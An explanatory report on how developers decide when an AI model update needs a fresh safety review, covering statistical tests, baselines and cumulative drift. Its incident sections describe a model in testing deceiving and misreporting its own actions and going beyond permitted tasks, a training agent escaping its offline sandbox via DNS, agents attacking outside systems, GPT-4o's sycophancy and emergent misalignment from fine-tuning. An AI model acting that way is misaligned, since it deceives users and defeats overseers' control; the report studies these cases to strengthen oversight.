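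Continuous monitoring also makes false alarms more likely. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 79% chance of at least one in a month. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this by using a fixed set of prompts and accumulating evidence as "e-values". An e-value works like the money held by someone who starts with $1 and keeps betting, at fair odds, that the model has changed. If it hasn't, the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks.

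### Why finding no significant difference is not enough

Suppose a developer tests both models on 100 questions and reviews the new one only if its gain is statistically significant. If the scores are near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so a model that had really improved by ten points would escape review about 70% of the time. Under this rule, the developer can avoid a review by running a smaller test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result may mean that two systems are equivalent or that there is too little data.

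*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than 11,000 paired trials, an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. If statistical significance alone triggered extra review, a developer with a large enough test would have to review nearly every model.

Non-inferiority testing avoids both problems. The developer first chooses a margin, *ε*, which is the largest change it is willing to accept. The new model passes only if the data rule out a larger change. For a dangerous ability, where a higher score is worse, the condition is

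*d* + 1.645 × SE < *ε*

The left-hand side is an upper limit that should exceed the true gain 95% of the time. Suppose the margin on the imaginary biology exam is three points and the new model scores one point higher than its baseline. With 1,000 questions and the two models' scores treated as unrelated, the upper limit is about 4.7 points, so the new model needs a review. If the scores are paired by question and the models' results differ on 10% of questions, the limit is about 2.6 points and the new model passes. Under this rule, poor data leads to more reviews, which gives the developer a reason to test properly.

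*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose an update lowers a model's quality by 0.20, the company can tolerate a loss of only 0.05, and the change is measured with a standard error of 0.10. A rule that releases the model unless the test detects excessive harm would release this update 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority rule would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

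The developer must choose the margin before seeing the results, or it could pick one that the model happens to meet. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports margins calculated from its data, but describes them only as limits on how large an effect could be. It treats one result, from 33 cases, as inconclusive because the limit was too wide.

The margin should also reflect the risk. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two points to compare accuracy because that is the smallest its paired tests could support, but it recommends a smaller one where a wrong action would be much worse than a review. If the risk requires a margin of one point and the test can support only two, the developer needs more test questions. If it can't get them, it should review the model.

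### Comparing models on several benchmarks

The EU Code's lighter treatment for similar models requires the new model to score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. Without that margin, almost no equally capable model would qualify. If two models are equally good, each has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. The chance that the new model scores no higher on all of ten independent benchmarks is therefore about

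(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%

If the developer ignores gains of up to two standard errors, the chance that an equally capable model passes rises to about 79%. Raising it to 95% requires ignoring gains of up to about 2.6 standard errors. On benchmarks of 1,000 questions with scores near 50%, 2.6 standard errors is nearly six percentage points if the developer treats the two models' scores as independent, or 2.6 points if it compares the models question by question and they disagree on 10% of questions. Real benchmarks overlap in what they test, so equally capable models would pass somewhat more often than calculated here.

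A six-point allowance is hard to call negligible and could hide a real gain. A non-inferiority test is stricter because it requires evidence that any gain is small, but it needs more data. With a three-point margin and models that disagree on 10% of questions, each benchmark would need about 1,500 questions for equal models to have an 80% chance of passing all ten. If only one benchmark were used, it would need about 700.

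A developer that requires a model to pass every benchmark doesn't have to make each test stricter as it adds benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues explain that a dangerous model must fall short of at least one requirement, and a valid test of that requirement already limits the chance of releasing it. Companies that look for signs of harm usually require stronger evidence from each test as they add more, to avoid false alarms, which makes real harm easier to miss. In a simulation with 32 areas of ability, where the model's loss in one area was just over the accepted limit, the harm-detection rule released the model in 99.7% of trials. The non-inferiority rule, which requires a pass on every benchmark, released it in 2.6%.

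Strict rules can also reject good updates. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on small models that recognise handwritten digits, and it rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy. They had only 35 to 37 test images for each digit, too few to support a margin of three points. Their other results are mostly simulations, so they haven't shown that the method is practical for large language models.

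The simulations also show how a developer can unintentionally evade a good test. If it tests 100 harmful versions of a model at the usual 5% level and releases any that passes, it has a 97.5% chance of releasing at least one. This could easily happen when a team keeps adjusting and retesting a model that has failed. To prevent it, the developer can use separate data to choose one version to test, or require stronger evidence for each version it tests.

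A developer shouldn't rely on an average when a dangerous gain may affect only one subject. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of combining benchmarks to detect a loss of accuracy, and the same methods can detect a gain. Pooling all the questions works best if the change affects every subject, while looking at the largest single change works best if it affects only one, such as biology. Fisher's method, which combines the strength of evidence from each benchmark, is a compromise.

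### Choosing the size of the trigger

In principle, the right trigger depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *F* be the cost of an unnecessary full assessment, *M* the cost of missing a dangerous change, and *p* the probability, given the test results, that the change is dangerous. If an assessment would prevent the harm, the developer should carry one out when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, minimizing the expected loss means reviewing any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Most alarms will then be false. Suppose 2 of every 100 updates are dangerous, and a trigger catches 95% of these but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Per 100 updates, the developer would carry out about 12 full assessments and find about two dangerous models. That could be a year's work for one team if each assessment takes a month, but it may still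 be better than releasing those two models.

Some harms, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, are hard to put a price on. Abbas and colleagues propose leaving these harms out of the cost calculation and setting a maximum acceptable probability for each instead. They also argue that the company running the system shouldn't set these limits alone, because looser limits make more of its products look acceptable. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the approach.

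The developer can turn a limit on misses into a trigger by combining it with the safety buffer. Let *A* be the alert level from the earlier buffer rule, *S*₀ the baseline's score and *σ* the standard error of the score difference. The model can gain *A* − *S*₀ points before it reaches the alert level. To have at least a 95% chance of catching a gain of that size, the developer should set the trigger at

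*t* = (*A* − *S*₀) − 1.645*σ*

The alert level already allows for growth before the next assessment and for tests that systematically understate ability. The last term allows for chance.

On the imaginary biology exam, the alert level was 60 points and the standard error was 2.2 points. For a baseline score of 50, the trigger should be a gain of about 6.3 points, which an unchanged model would reach about once in 400 tests. For a baseline of 56, the trigger falls to about 0.3 points, which an unchanged model would reach 44% of the time. A single trigger for all models would be too strict for the 50-point baseline or too lax for the 56-point one.

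Better measurement makes a strict trigger practical. If pairing reduces the standard error to one point, the trigger for the 56-point baseline rises to about 2.4 points, and an unchanged model would set it off less than 1% of the time. Once the baseline has reached the alert level, there is no room left for a safe gain, so the developer should fully assess every new version.

A margin chosen this way applies to only one comparison, so a series of acceptable gains can still add up to an unacceptable one. The formula also depends on the alert level, which is much less certain than the statistics. Asking more test questions won't settle how large the safety buffer should be.

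### Whether any company sets a number for behaviour

No known published frontier safety policy requires a new assessment when a model's behaviour changes by a stated amount. The review triggers described so far either leave behaviour out or, like those in the EU Code, include it without a stated limit on how much it may change. A company could still use such a limit internally.

The closest precedent is xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty, which it has since dropped. Each model was held to that fixed limit regardless of how earlier versions scored, so the dishonesty rate could have risen from 5% to 45% between versions without exceeding it.

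Industry guidance has focused on what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessments mentions tests of a model's ability to deceive, but excludes methods for determining whether a model is aligned (behaves as its developers intend). Rare behaviour also takes a lot of testing to measure, and developers may disagree about which changes are harmful. For example, a model that refuses more requests could be safer or merely less useful.

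These difficulties don't rule out a numerical trigger for behaviour that developers can provoke reliably. For example, a policy could require a full assessment unless a non-inferiority test showed that compliance with a fixed set of dangerous requests had risen by less than two percentage points. If the baseline and new models both complied about 10% of the time, the developer would need about 2,800 independent trials per model for the new model to have an 80% chance of passing. Software could run and grade most of these trials, so the test would take much less work than a month-long assessment. A two-point margin would be useless for behaviour that normally occurs once in a thousand conversations, because the rate could rise more than tenfold and stay within the margin.

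## Whether the triggers catch the changes that matter

Companies base most of their review triggers on compute, elapsed time or capability. Since early 2025, however, several models have behaved much worse after changes that involved little additional compute, time or capability. In some cases the developer had changed only the model's instructions or the software that runs it.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

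On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that this sycophancy raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

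OpenAI had kept the same underlying model and combined several changes to its later training. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that score well, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

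OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally gave good results, including on behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users with those of everyone else, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy either, though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

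The company therefore had to weigh good results from automated tests and user trials against the unease of a few testers, and it released the update. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought its biggest mistake was to put those results ahead of the testers' concerns. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI did not disclose how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out to be harmless, which would help show how much weight their unease deserved.

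Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

None of the usual triggers would have reliably caught this update. It probably added little compute and did not greatly increase capability. The rule on smaller updates in OpenAI's second safety framework, published that same month, covered only unexpected gains in ability. A six-month limit on accumulated improvements, like Anthropic's at the time, would have led to a full assessment of this version only if the deadline happened to fall then. The EU Code of Practice counts a change in a model's tendencies only if the change undermines the developer's reasons for accepting a systemic risk, and it is debatable whether flattery does.

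A full assessment might not have helped, because running OpenAI's existing tests again would probably have produced the same good results. OpenAI tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, whereas the people at risk here were asking for advice. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy and a rule that a bad result would stop the launch.

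OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". These rules still rely on judgement because OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would stop a release.

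### Emergent misalignment from a small training set

A small amount of training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

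The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to the size of the effect because the researchers chose those questions before seeing the answers.

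Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect did not appear with either set, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. It seemed to matter that the assistant in the examples was giving flawed code to someone who wanted working code.

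Compute is a very poor guide to a change like this. Suppose each training example was 500 tokens long and the original developer had trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier for the one-third rule, the ratio of new compute to old is roughly

*d*/*D* = (6,000 × 500)/(15 × 10¹²) = 1/5,000,000

The EU's threshold of one-third is more than a million times higher. A compute trigger low enough to catch this training run would also require a review after almost all other updates.

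Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on insecure code is only one of many possible causes of broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning had similar effects.

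Other models have proved less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They also trained each model on secure code and counted it as affected only if the version trained on insecure code behaved significantly worse. GPT-4o was affected again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were affected in both training runs. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned, although that test was less demanding because its questions about harm and safety overlapped with the training material.

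Schreiber and Goldstein think that developers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training sooner. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model they tested, had learned at least 93% of the coding task after eight of about 40 training steps, or roughly 1,000 examples, and was not yet significantly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping sooner could have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. But developers have to test behaviour during training to know when to stop, and most review triggers don't include such tests.

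It is also unclear how often emergent misalignment would arise by accident. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause it, but fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six small models on harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat, and only one became clearly misaligned, on 18% of answers.

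However, mixing ordinary chat into the training data may hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled its training, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under this instruction was still 22%. The researchers also retested the educational comparison on a newer model, GPT-4.1, which also misbehaved when the questions resembled its training prompts.

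Fine-tuning on good examples afterwards had a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 such examples, and their models passed the standard tests but could still misbehave when a question contained cues from the coding data. A screening test with a fixed list of questions could therefore miss the change. A developer would be more likely to find it by examining the new training data and writing some test questions that resemble it.

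Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on insecure code makes models more harmful, and the answer affects how widely developers should test. Giordani argues that it weakens a model's earlier training in good behaviour. He found that the fine-tuned model assigned a harmful answer about the same probability as the original model had before that earlier training. If he is right, harmless fine-tuning might cause some of the same damage, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5%. But Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training was just as susceptible, so lost safety training can't be the whole explanation.

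### Changes to Grok's instructions

A developer can change a model's behaviour without training it. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions publicly on the social network X, and it caused two scandals in 2025 after changes to its instructions. The first time, it brought up claims of a "white genocide". xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, began publishing its prompts, and added monitoring and review, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

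These controls did not prevent a worse failure in July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July accidentally restored some old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who are "politically correct", to follow the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

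xAI's explanation may be incomplete. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* described antisemitic replies from the previous weekend, when the company had changed Grok's published prompt. It also reported that Grok had criticised myths about Jewish control of Hollywood before that change, but endorsed a version of them afterwards. Since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, a few replies can't show which change was responsible.

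Compute had not increased and neither change added a new capability, so rules based on compute or capabilities would not have triggered a review. xAI could have required a short behaviour test whenever anyone altered the instructions or the code that assembles them. It ran such tests after the failure, trying different versions of the instructions until it found the lines responsible. Tests run beforehand would have needed realistic conversations, because the old instructions made Grok copy the views of earlier posts in a thread. A test that asked one neutral question at a time might have found nothing wrong.

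xAI removed the old instructions, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt. Publication allows outsiders to notice changes in the prompt, but they can't see other code that may add to it, which is where xAI located the July fault.

### Faults in the systems that run a model

A model's answers can change without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three software faults that lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

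The other two faults arose on servers that use Google's TPU chips. One occasionally made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other could make it overlook the most likely next word. Engineers had been using a workaround for a related error since December 2024. They removed the workaround when they thought they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper fault.

Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not reveal these problems. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. If misrouting had reduced accuracy by 50 points on 0.8% of requests, the overall score would have fallen by only 0.4 points. Some users would still have had a much worse experience, because the system tended to keep sending a conversation to the same wrong server. About 30% of people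 who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and finished rolling out the last fix on 18 September.

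Anthropic's review trigger covered improvements, so it did not apply to a model that was getting worse. Anthropic also did not report that any of the faults had made Claude dangerous. The incident matters more because developers usually test a model on systems that are working properly, and their assessments assume those systems will stay that way. A similar fault in software that blocks dangerous requests could weaken that safeguard without changing the model. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. Continuous testing would catch some changes that a test at release can't.

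### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing the New York Times, also attributes the decision to the company's safety standards.

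OpenAI had partly been trying to fix a different weakness, which was that earlier models could be "lazy" and give up when a task became difficult. The new model was less prone to this, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off with safety. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model persistent and making sure it did nothing unsafe or unauthorised. A change that raises a model's benchmark scores may therefore also make its behaviour worse.

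The version number suggests a modest update, and a developer might reasonably have predicted its gain in capability. OpenAI's rule for smaller updates would not have required a new assessment for a predicted gain. OpenAI tested the model's behaviour anyway and acted on the result, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o update. The case is the best evidence so far that a review before release can stop a model because of its behaviour. However, the press reports do not give the two models' rates of deception or the level OpenAI considers acceptable, so outsiders can't tell how badly the new model failed.

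A model can also pass review and still behave worse than its predecessors in some respects. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

### Review before internal use

A model can cause harm during training or testing, even if the public can't use it. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI had meant the agent to work offline. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further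 precautions. The agent was not running on GPT-6.1 Astra.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that year, during a cybersecurity test in the summer. Investigators then found that agents had used similar methods against United Nations and Australian government systems.

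Triggers tied to public release, such as Google's and California's, come too late for these cases. Anthropic's rule covers internal models, but it gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis, and the agent in September was loose for less than three hours.

The EU Code offers a better starting point, because it lets developers tie screening tests to a stage of development or to the tools a model can use. A company could require a test before a model first gets internet access, runs without supervision or works on the company's own code. It could repeat the test as training continues, since a model that was safe with a tool one week may use it differently a month later.

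Even then, the company has to run a model to test it, and the Hugging Face attack began during a test. The company therefore needs to secure the test environment before it knows what the model can do. A month-long assessment of every snapshot from a training run would also be impractical. For internal models, it seems more realistic to combine quick tests with a check of the barriers around the model and monitoring that can stop it automatically. On 20 September, an automatic stop could have cut the delay after the alert from hours to seconds, though automatic stops would also interrupt some harmless runs.

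A model that fails its review may still be used inside the company. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that internal models may not have to meet the same one. The company plans to keep the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further, so staff may go on working with a later version of a model they considered unfit for release.

### The cost of reviewing every update

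The main reply to these cases is that most updates cause no serious harm, and reviewing all of them would take effort away from reviewing the riskiest models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, each combining many smaller adjustments. If each had needed a month-long full assessment, the work would have taken one team five months. The team would have spent much of that time testing whether a model that had mainly become friendlier could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and would have had less time to test new models that might provide such help.

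This is a strong argument against a full assessment after every update, but a weaker one against quick behaviour tests. Comparing how often the two versions of GPT-4o endorsed a bad decision would have taken little work compared with withdrawing the update.

Quick tests can also raise false alarms, which become more likely as a developer tests more kinds of behaviour. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms if each one delayed a launch by a month. They could instead repeat the failed test with new questions, which might take a day, and begin a longer review only if the model failed again.

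### What the known cases leave out

People hear about an update mainly when something goes wrong. OpenAI and xAI published explanations after public embarrassments involving their chatbots, and Anthropic said that it does not usually share so much detail about its systems. Companies seldom report reviews that found no problems, and they may never learn about harm caused by an update they did not review. These incidents show that compute and capability triggers can miss serious changes, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

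OpenAI's count of five GPT-4o updates is one of the few totals available, but it is too small to give a precise failure rate. If the April update was one of the five, the observed failure rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72%. Even this range may be unreliable, because OpenAI published the total only after a failure, and because updates meant to change a model's personality are more likely than most to affect its behaviour.

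The experiments on emergent misalignment have less of this problem, since Schreiber and Goldstein also reported the models that were unaffected. But the researchers chose harmful training data, so their results don't show how often a company's ordinary updates have the same effect.

A developer could check whether its triggers miss serious problems by giving a full behavioural review to a random sample of the updates they let through. If it reviewed 60 and found no serious problem, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 such updates had a serious problem the review could detect. It would need to review about 300 to lower that limit to one in 100, which is more than most developers could do in a year.

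## What happens when each new version becomes the baseline

A developer can measure the right kind of drift and still miss a large change that builds up over several versions if it uses each new version as the baseline for the next.

### Four releases and three baselines

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then releases four successors, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. The developer's policy requires a full assessment after a fourfold rise. The table shows the rise it would measure at each release.

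| Release | Compared with the original | Rolling baseline | Last-assessed baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3× | 3×, no review | 3×, no review | 3×, no review |
| Second | 9× | 3×, no review | 9×, review | 9×, review |
| Third | 27× | 3×, no review | 3×, no review | 27×, review |
| Fourth | 81× | 3×, no review | 9×, review | 81×, review |

With a rolling baseline, the developer never has to do another full assessment, even though the fourth release has 81 times the effective compute of the only model it has assessed. This gap would build up in about 15 months at Anthropic's earlier estimate of 35-fold growth a year, or in two years at the ninefold annual growth that Anthropic uses as an illustration in its current policy.

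If the baseline is the last model assessed, the developer assesses every second release. It can release a model without a full assessment only if that model has less than four times the effective compute of a model it has already assessed. With a fixed baseline, the developer assesses every release from the second onwards.

If each doubling of compute adds 5 points on the imaginary biology exam, a threefold rise adds about 8. A model that started at 30 would reach about 62 by the fourth release, above the alert level of 60. A developer with a last-assessed baseline would fully assess that release and discover this. A developer with a rolling baseline might miss this, because its policy would require only a screening test.

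A rolling baseline also gives a developer a reason to divide its work into small releases. A company could avoid review of a ninefold rise in compute by first releasing a model with a threefold rise. This wouldn't work with the baseline Anthropic used in 2025, which was the last model it had assessed, though the company's current baseline can also move after a less thorough analysis.

### A failure rate that rises half a point at a time

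The same problem can affect behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of test conversations, and a policy allows each update to raise this rate by half a percentage point. With a rolling baseline, the developer could release ten updates that together raised the rate to 6%, even though each one followed the policy.

An allowance set as a proportion of the current rate could permit much more drift. If each update can raise the rate by half, ten updates could take it from 1% to about 58%, since 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

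With a fixed baseline and a half-point allowance, the developer couldn't release any version above 1.5% without a full assessment. With a last-assessed baseline, the developer would have to assess the second update, because its 2% failure rate would be a full point above the original. If reviewers approved it, 2% would become the new baseline. After ten updates and five full assessments, the rate could still be 6%. A last-assessed baseline makes someone examine the accumulated change, but it doesn't limit the failure rate unless reviewers also apply an absolute standard, such as rejecting any model above 3%.

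An older baseline also makes gradual drift easier to detect. Suppose the measured rate starts at 1% and rises by half a point with each update. By the standard formula for 80% power, a developer needs about 7,700 trials per model to detect the first rise and about 34,000 to detect the tenth, from 5.5% to 6%. Comparing the tenth update with the original model takes only about 210 trials per model, because the difference is five points instead of half a point.

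### Why small steps do not limit the total

Some measures of drift add up predictably. If the first and last versions of a model get different results on a question, two consecutive versions must have differed on it. The disagreement rate between the first and last versions therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates for the individual updates. Ten updates that each change the results on 1% of questions can change at most 10% in total. But a limit on each update doesn't limit the total drift, because the developer can always release another update.

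Kullback-Leibler divergence can grow much faster than the sum of its steps. In a simple case, the developer scores each answer for how agreeable it is, and the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, *σ*, for every version. If an update moves the average by *δ*, the divergence is

KL = *δ*²/(2*σ*²)

Ten equal updates in the same direction move the average by 10*δ*, so the divergence between the first and last versions is

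KL = (10*δ*)²/(2*σ*²) = 100 × *δ*²/(2*σ*²)

If each of ten updates has a divergence of 0.01 from the version before it, the last version has a divergence of 1.0 from the original. A developer that added up its ten measurements would get 0.1, a tenth of the true figure. After one update, about 56% of answers are more agreeable than the previous version's average, but after ten, about 92% are more agreeable than the original's average.

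The population stability index behaves similarly because it combines divergences in both directions. With ten bands, each update in this example would have an index of about 0.02, which a lender would call stable. The index between the first and last versions would be about 1.8, seven times the usual cut-off for a major shift.

This result doesn't require bell curves. If ten updates lower a model's refusal rate from 90% to 80%, one percentage point at a time, the divergences between consecutive versions add up to about 0.004. The divergence between the first and last versions is about 0.037, roughly nine times as large.

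Divergence grows this quickly only when the updates shift behaviour in the same direction. If each of the ten bell-curve updates had changed an unrelated aspect of behaviour, the total would have been 0.1. If later updates had reversed earlier ones, it could have been zero. Updates might well shift behaviour in the same direction if a developer keeps training a model for user approval, as OpenAI did in part with GPT-4o.

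A developer that no longer has the original model can estimate the worst-case total divergence by adding the square roots of the recorded divergences and squaring the sum. For ten steps of 0.01 each, this gives (10 × 0.1)² = 1.0. The method is exact for bell curves with the same spread but only approximate for other patterns of behaviour, so it is better to compare the original and current models directly if both are available.

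### When a lucky test result chooses the next baseline

Random errors in a test don't cancel out if the developer releases only the models that pass. Suppose a new model passes if its measured gain on the biology exam is less than three points, and the standard error is 2.2 points. A model with a true gain of five points will pass about 18% of the time, and the developer may keep submitting models until one passes.

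The candidates that pass will be the ones the test happened to underestimate. On average, they will appear to have gained 1.8 points when they have actually gained five. With a rolling baseline, the chosen candidate becomes the standard for the next release. If the developer retests it, its score will probably rise, but the increase will not count as drift because the model is now the baseline. Four such releases would raise the true score by 20 points, the whole distance between the alert level and the capability threshold, while the recorded gains would average about seven in total.

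Keeping the old test score as the baseline would help. The next model would then seem to have made both the hidden gain and its own, and would probably need a review.

With a last-assessed or fixed baseline, a lucky result can still let one model through, but it doesn't make the standard more lenient for the next.

### Simulations of repeated approval

Statisticians who study drug trials call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem for medical software. The paper's concern is a fall in accuracy, but the reasoning also applies to a rise in dangerous ability.

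In the simulations, a manufacturer kept proposing new versions of software that detects a disease. Each version had a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it caught) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared). A new version could replace an earlier one if tests showed it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the manufacturer alternated which one it lowered. Each update was acceptable by itself, but every two in a row lowered both measures. When the policy compared each proposal with the version in use, it approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from about 79% to 71.5%, and specificity from about 79% to 72%. When the policy compared every proposal with the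 original version, it approved about one update, and both measures stayed at about 78%.

The rolling baseline did better in the second simulation. The software started at about 70% on both measures, and the proposals improved for a while before alternating between decline and improvement. The fixed baseline was too easy to beat, so the policy approved about 42 updates, including many that were worse than the version they replaced, and both measures ended at about 75%. With a rolling baseline, the policy approved only about three, and both measures reached 80%.

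These simulations show that a fixed baseline protects the original standard but not any improvement on it. If a developer reduces a model's rate of dangerous help from 10% to 1%, a rule that compares new versions with the original would let the rate climb most of the way back to 10%. The proposals were artificial, and Feng and colleagues designed the first series to cause bio-creep, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice.

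### The case for updating the baseline

The best argument for a rolling baseline is that the developer is usually choosing between the new version and the current one. Suppose the original model gave dangerous help 1% of the time, the current version does so 5.5% of the time, and an update would reduce this to 5%. The update is much worse than the original, but if review against a fixed baseline delays it by a month, people will spend that month using the current version, which gives dangerous help more often.

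However, this argument concerns which version people should use in the meantime. The developer could release the improvement at once and still investigate why both versions are so much worse than the original.

Good changes also count as drift under many measures. If a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests more often, its answers may differ from the original's on a large share of test questions. If the baseline stays fixed and disagreement with it triggers review, every later version would need a full assessment because of an improvement reviewers had already examined. Measuring only harmful changes would avoid this, but a later version could then lose the improvement without triggering a review.

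If the baseline stays fixed, every new release eventually triggers a review. In the example with four releases, this happened from the second release on, so later results didn't help the developer decide which models deserved most attention. If a company made ten such releases a year and each assessment took a month, one team would spend ten months on them. A company that can spare a team for this may as well assess every release without a trigger.

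Old models also become harder to use for comparison. Developers retire them, the software and hardware they ran on may change, and the benchmarks from their time may no longer distinguish recent models from one another.

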